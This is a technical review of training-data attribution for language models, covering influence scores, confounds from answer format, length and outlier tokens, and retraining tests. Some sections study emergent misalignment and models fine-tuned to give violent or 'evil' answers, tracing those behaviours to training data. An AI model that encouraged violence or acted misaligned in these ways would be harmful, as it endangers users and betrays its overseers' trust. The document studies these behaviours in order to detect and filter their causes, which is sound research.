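The four arithmetic families came in the same order on both measures. With only four families, this would happen by chance one time in 24. Worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so removing them may have removed examples of the answer format as well as of arithmetic. Removing any arithmetic family left less arithmetic in the data than removing random sequences did, while removing web text left more. These differences could explain the gain from removing web text and part of the smaller losses.

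The average score of each family was close to zero because helpful and harmful sequences largely cancelled out. Yet a model trained without any of the worked examples solved no problems. Adding up the sequence scores would have badly underestimated that effect. When deciding about a whole source of data, it is better to remove the source and retrain than to rely on the sum of its scores.

All these results come from one kind of synthetic arithmetic, one test format and small models, and most of the windows used a single seed. Accuracy changed by only a few problems within the windows that Lee and colleagues checked, so the scores explain a fall in the loss more than the later jump in problems solved. SOURCE and TrackStar needed more computation than was available, so it is unknown whether either would have done better over the full run.

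### Why near-perfect scores don't extend to pretraining

The 0.983 for GPT-2 and the results of about 0.2 for a full pretraining run are compatible because the tests applied the same method to very different training runs. A small change that grows by 0.45% per step is multiplied by about 1.6 over 100 steps, 6 over 400 and more than $10^{59}$ over 30,518.

Overflow occurs only in the last stage of the problem. In the smaller model, the correlation had already vanished at 400 steps, even though six-fold growth is harmless for 32-bit arithmetic. The linear-approximation errors that Deng and colleagues measured are a more likely cause, because they grow faster than the change itself.

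Fine-tuning also avoids the unstable first steps of pretraining. MAGIC's accuracy on a fine-tuning run is therefore good evidence of how accurate it would be on similar runs of similar length, but very little evidence of how accurate it would be for a sequence that a model saw 50,000 steps before the end of pretraining.

### Tests when full retraining costs too much

Training the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model 100 times would take about 560,000 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier. Retraining it 100 times over a window of 100 steps would take 7% of one training run, or about 390 GPU-hours. This tests whether the scores are right within that window, so claims about their accuracy should be limited to it. Repeating the test with windows of 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps would show the window length at which the predictions begin to fail for that model and batch size.

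Short continued training runs can also test whether scores are useful for choosing data. Jiao and colleagues start from one early and one late checkpoint, train on the selected data for only 200 steps as the learning rate falls, and then measure performance on seven benchmarks. A good result shows that the selected data helped as a group, but not that the method ranked individual examples correctly.

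Complete retraining takes less compute with a smaller model, but repeated runs still require a lot. Training the 70-million-parameter Pythia model 100 times on the full stream would take about 28,000 GPU-hours, five times as much as training the 1.4-billion-parameter model once. Even the small model will therefore usually need a shorter run or less data, and either change makes attribution easier. A method that fails under these easier conditions is unlikely to work on the large model, but one that succeeds still needs a test on the large model, even if only over a short window.

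Planting facts gives a test with a known answer at any scale. A researcher invents a fact, adds it to only a few training sequences and checks whether the method finds those sequences when the model recalls the fact. Bergson includes a generator for synthetic facts and measures how highly a method ranks the training text that logically implies the answer.

If the planted text repeats the wording of the question, a search engine will find it too, so Jiao and colleagues paraphrase to reduce the overlap. The data should also include similar sentences about other invented people or places, and the researcher should train once without the planted text to confirm that the model can't guess the answer. A method that passes this test can find a strong, isolated cause. But most behaviour depends on many weaker influences, and ranking those correctly is harder and isn't tested by a planted fact.

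## Reading the top-ranked sequences, and confirming the link by changing the data

A score can correctly predict the effect of retraining and still mislead the person who reads the sequence. Suppose that removing a geography quiz from the training data would make the false answer "Sydney" less likely, as its score predicts. The score would be the same whether the quiz taught the model that Sydney is Australia's capital or only taught it to answer such questions with a single word, which would make many short answers more likely.

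Readers also tend to find the explanation they expect, and Kowal and colleagues warn that this confirmation bias, along with differences between readers, makes this kind of inspection unreliable. One precaution is to mix the 50 highest-scoring sequences with the 50 lowest-scoring and 50 random ones, hide the scores, and ask someone to record the subject, format and length of each. If 30 of the top 50 are quizzes but only 3 of the random 50 are, quizzes are about ten times as common at the top as in the data. If 30 of the bottom 50 are quizzes too, the quiz format affects a score's size more than its sign.

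### Shared answer format

A training example can score highly because its answer has the same format as the query's, even if the two have nothing else in common. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, measured this by varying the task and the format separately. They rewrote questions from each of five benchmarks in seven formats. The benchmarks were TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (reading comprehension), GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of code).

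| Type of answer | Formats |
|---|---|
| Binary judgement | True/False, Yes/No |
| Choice of four | A–D, 1–4, W–Z, a–d |
| Structured text | JSON, which puts the answer in a labelled field |

They computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone for 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets. They left out the parameters that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers, so that shared answer words alone couldn't make the gradients similar. They then averaged the cosine similarity between the gradients of every example in one dataset and every example in another.

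Noisy gradients lower this average, so Kim and colleagues correct for the noise. If $\hat c(A,B)$ is the average similarity between datasets $A$ and $B$, and $c_A$ is the average similarity between different examples within $A$, the corrected value is

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

For example, with an average of 0.08 between the datasets and 0.25 and 0.16 within them, the corrected similarity is 0.4.

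The corrected similarity was about 0.4 between datasets with the same type of answer but different tasks, and about 0 between versions of the same benchmark with different types of answer. As a baseline, 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither task nor type of answer averaged −0.001, and none exceeded 0.03. The type of answer mattered more than the task in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, at ten Pythia checkpoints, at ten OLMo checkpoints from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens, and at each later stage of OLMo's training.

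The same pattern appears in data researchers selected for real use. LESS, a method Xia and colleagues published in 2024, chooses fine-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a target task. Xia and colleagues interpret this resemblance as evidence that the examples call for the same reasoning skills. Kim and colleagues examined the published selections of 13,533 examples for each of three targets, drawn from a pool of about 270,000. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, as in the pool. Step-by-step solutions were 2.4 times as common in the selection for BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test.

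A program assigned these formats, and its labels matched human labels on 27 of 30 examples. The ratios can also give the wrong impression of what LESS mostly selected. Single-letter answers made up only 0.9% of the pool, so even after the increase they make up about 3% of the MMLU selection. Long answers changed much more in absolute terms, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection.

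Kim and colleagues dispute that similar gradients show a shared skill, but not that LESS improves benchmark results, since practice in the right format may well help a model with a test. Their evidence comes from plain gradients, without a curvature correction, on fine-tuning examples with short, rigid answers in English. Their averages could also hide strong similarity between individual examples, because two TriviaQA questions usually concern different facts. When the same 64 questions appear in two formats, only one pair in 64 consists of the same question in both formats.

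Studies of pretraining documents have found connections that involve more than format. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Ruis and colleagues, finds that a document often has a similar influence on different questions that require the same kind of reasoning. The most influential documents often show how to reach a solution, for instance with a formula or code, but usually don't contain the answer. Grosse and colleagues also found more abstract connections in larger models, such as the one to the story of the ship's computer.

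These findings are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, because a few documents can be strongly connected to a query even when the average similarity between datasets is near zero. But worked solutions share a layout as well as a procedure, so the pretraining studies don't rule out a contribution from format.

Sequences that share the query's format usually score higher because of it. A researcher can check for this by asking the same question in several formats and seeing which sequences keep their high scores. Subtracting the gradient of an unrelated query in the same format also cancels much of the format's effect. The difference between "Sydney" and "Canberra" already cancels some of it, since both are one-word answers to the same question.

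### Length and gradient size

A sequence's length can affect its score by changing the size of its gradient. Whether the score rises or falls depends on whether the software sums or averages the tokens' losses. If every token's gradient has a size of 1 and the gradients are independent, their sum over $T$ tokens has a typical size of $\sqrt T$, while their average has a typical size of $1/\sqrt T$.

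| Answer length | Size of the summed gradient | Size of the averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 2 | 0.5 |
| 400 tokens | 20 | 0.05 |

Summing gives the long answer a gradient ten times as large as the short one's, and averaging does the reverse. A larger gradient makes a score larger in magnitude without changing its sign, so sequences with large gradients tend to fill both ends of the ranking.

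LESS uses cosine similarity to keep gradient size from dominating, but Kim and colleagues cite other work in which the size of LESS's influence scores still depended on answer length. It therefore helps to list each sequence's length and gradient size beside its score, and to compare the rankings with and without scaling by gradient size. A sequence that ranks highly only after scaling may be relevant to the query but have little effect on it.

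### Isolated outlier tokens

A few tokens can account for most of a document's score. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in the toxicity experiment described earlier. A positive outlier can push an irrelevant document to the top, and a negative one can cancel the contribution of a relevant passage.

Besides subtracting the query gradient for harmless text, Coalson and colleagues favoured documents with many high-scoring tokens over those with one extreme score. For each document, they counted the tokens in the top 1% of all scores and added up those tokens' scores. They then put the count and the sum on a common scale and took their harmonic mean.

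Suppose one document has a single high-scoring token with a score of 50, and another has ten with a score of 4 each. The first ranks higher by total score, 50 to 40. Dividing each document's count and total by the larger count and the larger total gives the first document 0.1 for count and 1 for total, and the second document 1 for count and 0.8 for total. The harmonic means are 0.18 and 0.89, so the second document now ranks higher.

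Even with both controls, Coalson and colleagues sometimes found high-scoring documents that consisted mostly of repeated tokens. A practical check is to remove a document's three highest token scores and rank it again. If it falls from the top 100 to the middle of the ranking, attributing its influence to its subject would be misleading.

### One unrepresentative prompt

A single prompt contains much that is incidental to the behaviour under study. In one of Kowal and colleagues' examples, a model fine-tuned on harmful opinions was asked about revenge. Its answer encouraged violence, but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The researchers grouped the training text with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. For this answer, an ordinary influence function gave the highest scores to features such as legal terms, tax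 relief and food.

Their method, Concept Influence, uses a direction in the model's activations as the query. Its top features for the same answer concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. This is one chosen example, but their retraining tests also favoured the method. Training on only the 10–20% of examples that the attribution methods ranked highest could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1 to about 10 out of 100.

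The method is still expensive, so Kowal and colleagues also derived faster versions. If $v$ is the direction and $a(x,y)$ is the model's activation on prompt $x$ with answer $y$, the two fast scores are

$$\text{Projection Difference}=v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big],\qquad \text{Vector Filter}=v\cdot a(x,y)$$

Here $y$ is the answer in the training data and $y'$ is the model's own answer before fine-tuning. Both versions drop the curvature matrix and the details of how parameters affect activations.

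| Method | Seconds to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

The times for the first two methods exclude the work of fitting the curvature.

The fast versions lose accuracy when the training text is very different from the text used to measure the trait. When the training data consisted of mathematical errors and the trait was "evil", Vector Filter sometimes completely failed to identify the harmful examples, and Projection Difference became less reliable than influence functions. The model may not represent a wrong sum as evil, even if training on many wrong sums makes its later answers worse. The full version of Concept Influence can detect such effects because it uses gradients.

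When the two kinds of text were similar, the fast versions did well. Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of real conversations. Training on all the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Kowal and colleagues recommend the fast methods when the training and test domains match closely, and gradient methods when they differ.

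On three of the four harmful datasets, Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45, so defining the behaviour differently can change the ranking considerably. Using a single prompt usually raises the scores of text that shares the prompt's incidental features, while text that promotes the same behaviour in other words may score near zero or negative. The simplest control is to split the prompts in half and compute a ranking from each half. If the top sequences differ, the ranking reflects the prompts more than the behaviour.

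### Effects that don't add up across a group

Reading ten similar sequences with high scores suggests that together they matter ten times as much as one. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for the way similar examples overlap. Let $\delta_i$ be the shift in the parameters that the ordinary influence function predicts from removing example $i$, and let $H_f$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the query. The estimated effect of removing a group $S$ is then

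$$\Delta_S\approx\nabla f^\top\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i+\frac12\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}\delta_i^\top H_f\,\delta_j$$

The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second depends on every pair of examples. If the query is a loss with positive curvature, a pair adds to the loss when its two examples shift the parameters in similar directions, and reduces it when the shifts are in opposite directions.

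Suppose a model has one parameter, and the query loss has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 1. Removing a helpful example shifts the parameter by 0.5, and removing a harmful one shifts it by −0.5. The table gives the change in loss for two similar examples.

| Change to the data | Sum of scores | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Remove two helpful examples | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Remove two harmful examples | −1.0 | −0.5 |
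| Add two helpful examples | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The sum of scores therefore underestimates the damage from removing helpful text and overestimates the benefit of removing harmful text or adding more helpful text. For a simple classifier, Heo and colleagues prove that two similar examples with the same label overlap in this way, while two similar examples with different labels help more together than the sum of their scores. The pair with different labels helps the classifier locate the boundary between the classes.

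The extra term improved predictions of group removal in six tests on small models, the largest being the image classifier ResNet-9. Heo and colleagues also used it to choose fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter language model, adding one example at a time and penalising candidates that resembled those already chosen. Their method gave the best results on five of seven tasks, whereas choosing by ordinary influence did worse than choosing at random. These results are good evidence for avoiding repetition when selecting data, but they don't show how accurately the formula predicts group effects in language models. The shifts $\delta_i$ still come from the ordinary influence function, so any errors in them remain.

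The best control is to remove the whole group and retrain. The arithmetic models lost their skill when retrained without one family of examples, even though that family's average score was close to zero.

### Changing the data

Retraining can also test rival explanations that predict different results. For the geography quiz, one experiment would change "Sydney" to "Canberra" and keep the layout. Another would keep the claim about Sydney but rewrite it as ordinary prose. The claim mattered if only the first change makes the false answer less likely, and the format mattered if only the second does.

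Most published interventions are less precise because they remove or suppress a large amount of text at once. Three cases show how far such experiments can support a causal claim.

#### Toxic text

When Coalson and colleagues removed the top 10% of documents, toxicity fell by at most 10%, as described earlier. They then used the controls for outliers and common words to select 2% of the tokens in a billion-token sample of web text, and included one neighbouring token on each side as context. During training, the model received a penalty for predicting the selected tokens, $T$:

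$$L=-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j})+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

The table shows how often at least one of 25 completions of a prompt was toxic. The filter in the third column replaced every training example that a toxicity classifier had flagged.

| Model | Ordinary training | Toxicity filter | IF-GUIDE | Increase in perplexity with IF-GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
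| Pythia-160M | 0.560 | 0.304 | 0.054 | 4% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.575 | 0.334 | 0.085 | 5% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.591 | 0.357 | 0.065 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.085 | 29% |

IF-GUIDE reduced this rate 7- to 10-fold, and the average toxicity of the worst completion 4- to 5.5-fold. These figures are for explicit toxicity, such as insults. Matlin and colleagues give a 4- to 10-fold reduction for implicit toxicity too, but in Coalson and colleagues' own results the reduction was mostly 2- to 3-fold. The two larger models also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

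The penalty is a stronger treatment than removal. Ordinary training gives each token's loss a weight of 1, removal reduces the weight to 0, and the penalty with $\lambda=1$ makes it −1. Coalson and colleagues also tried $\lambda=0$, which only leaves the selected tokens out of the loss, and report that it still worked better than the toxicity filter. The choice of tokens was therefore useful even without the penalty.

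The result depended strongly on the context setting. For Pythia-410M, the toxic-completion rate was 0.43 with no neighbouring tokens, 0.09 with one and 0.45 with two. Coalson and colleagues think the two-token setting captured too much harmless text. The setting therefore needs to be tested again before anyone uses it on another corpus.

The penalty probably taught the model to avoid toxic text rather than leaving it without knowledge of such text. When Coalson and colleagues shifted the treated model's activations away from those typical of toxic prompts, its output became almost always toxic, which they take as evidence that it had learned to suppress toxicity. The experiment therefore shows that the selected tokens are a good target for training against toxicity, but it doesn't show how toxic the model would have been if it had never seen them.

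#### Biosecurity knowledge

The token-filtering test by Quirke and colleagues is closer to a direct test of attribution, because it only removes tokens from the loss. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered biosecurity knowledge out of its pretraining data. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from a collection of text containing such knowledge. With 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, this is about 990 steps. They then used MAGIC to score each token for its effect on a multiple-choice biosecurity test.

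In this test, removing the top 10% of tokens raised the loss by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003, so the effect was not simply due to losing a tenth of the data. The effect is still small in absolute terms. If the loss is for a single answer token, an increase of 0.062 would lower a probability of 50% to about 47%.

Quirke and colleagues describe one retrained model for each condition, and repeated runs would show how much the two figures vary. Because the query was multiple-choice, some of the selected tokens may have helped the model answer multiple-choice questions in general. Testing the same two models on multiple-choice history questions, for example, would distinguish a loss of that general ability from a loss of biosecurity knowledge.

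#### Emergent misalignment

The third case has a more demanding control: filtering with WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text. According to Quirke and colleagues, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) used Bergson's policy-gradient query to trace emergent misalignment to fine-tuning data. Filtering the data by influence reduced misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, and sometimes more.

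Comparing attribution with a classifier is more informative than comparing it with random removal, because it shows whether attribution does better than looking for harmful content. Where the two perform equally well, the classifier is usually the better choice because it takes much less computation. Attribution is most useful for text that looks harmless but still contributes to the behaviour. To test whether the data contains such text, a researcher could remove only the examples that attribution scores highly and the classifier labels safe.

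### Which claim the evidence supports

Matlin and colleagues propose five questions about attribution evidence. The questions can be answered in any order, but answering one doesn't answer the others.

| Question | Evidence needed | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Scores for a stated query and a stated change to the data | That more of the same data would help later |
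| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the text and comparing rival explanations | That the model depends on the pattern the reader noticed |
| Does the relationship predict new results? | Predictions tested on evidence not used to make them | That changing the training data would have the predicted effect |
| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that also measures side effects | That the original explanation was right, or that the change works elsewhere |
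| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of the model's internal workings | That this account identifies the best data for future training |

The biosecurity test supports a claim about which data contributed, because removing high-scoring tokens had a much larger effect than removing random ones. It also answers the fourth question, but only for one fine-tuning run and one test. Comparing the predicted and measured increases in loss would have given stronger evidence about the scores themselves.

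Matlin and colleagues see the failed removal of documents in IF-GUIDE as a sign that whole documents were the wrong unit. They treat the dense clusters of high-scoring tokens as a possible explanation, and the penalty experiment as limited evidence on the fourth and fifth questions. Tokens chosen with one model also worked for others, but all these models were trained on the same text. It remains open whether the properties that identified harmful tokens would work on a different corpus, or would do better than a token classifier that needs little compute, once the compute used to calculate influence is counted.

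Jaburi and colleagues' experiment is also relevant to the fourth question. Their filter was useful, since it reduced misalignment as much as a harmful-text classifier did, but the result doesn't show why the selected examples caused misalignment. A model fine-tuned on different data might also respond differently.

### A short form for reporting a finding

Matlin and colleagues recommend reporting the sign, size and rank of influence separately, because a high rank correlation can hide reversed signs or effects close to zero. They also recommend varying the query's wording, the checkpoint and the method. The form below includes these points and the controls for misreading, using the biosecurity test as an example.

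| Item | Biosecurity example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and query | Performance on a multiple-choice biosecurity test, measured by its loss |
| Model and training run | A 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned with LoRA on 130 million tokens |
| Record of the data | Exact, since the researchers carried out the run themselves |
| Method, unit and change | MAGIC, single tokens, weight in the loss reduced from 1 to 0 |
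| Sign, size and rank | Top 10% of tokens by predicted benefit to the test; predicted change in loss not reported |
| Variations tried | No other queries, checkpoints or methods reported |
| Rival explanations | Random removal tested; answer format, length and outlier tokens not tested |
| Result of changing the data | Loss up by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens; one model described for each |
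| Side effects | Not reported |
| Claim | As a group, these tokens improved this model's performance on this test |
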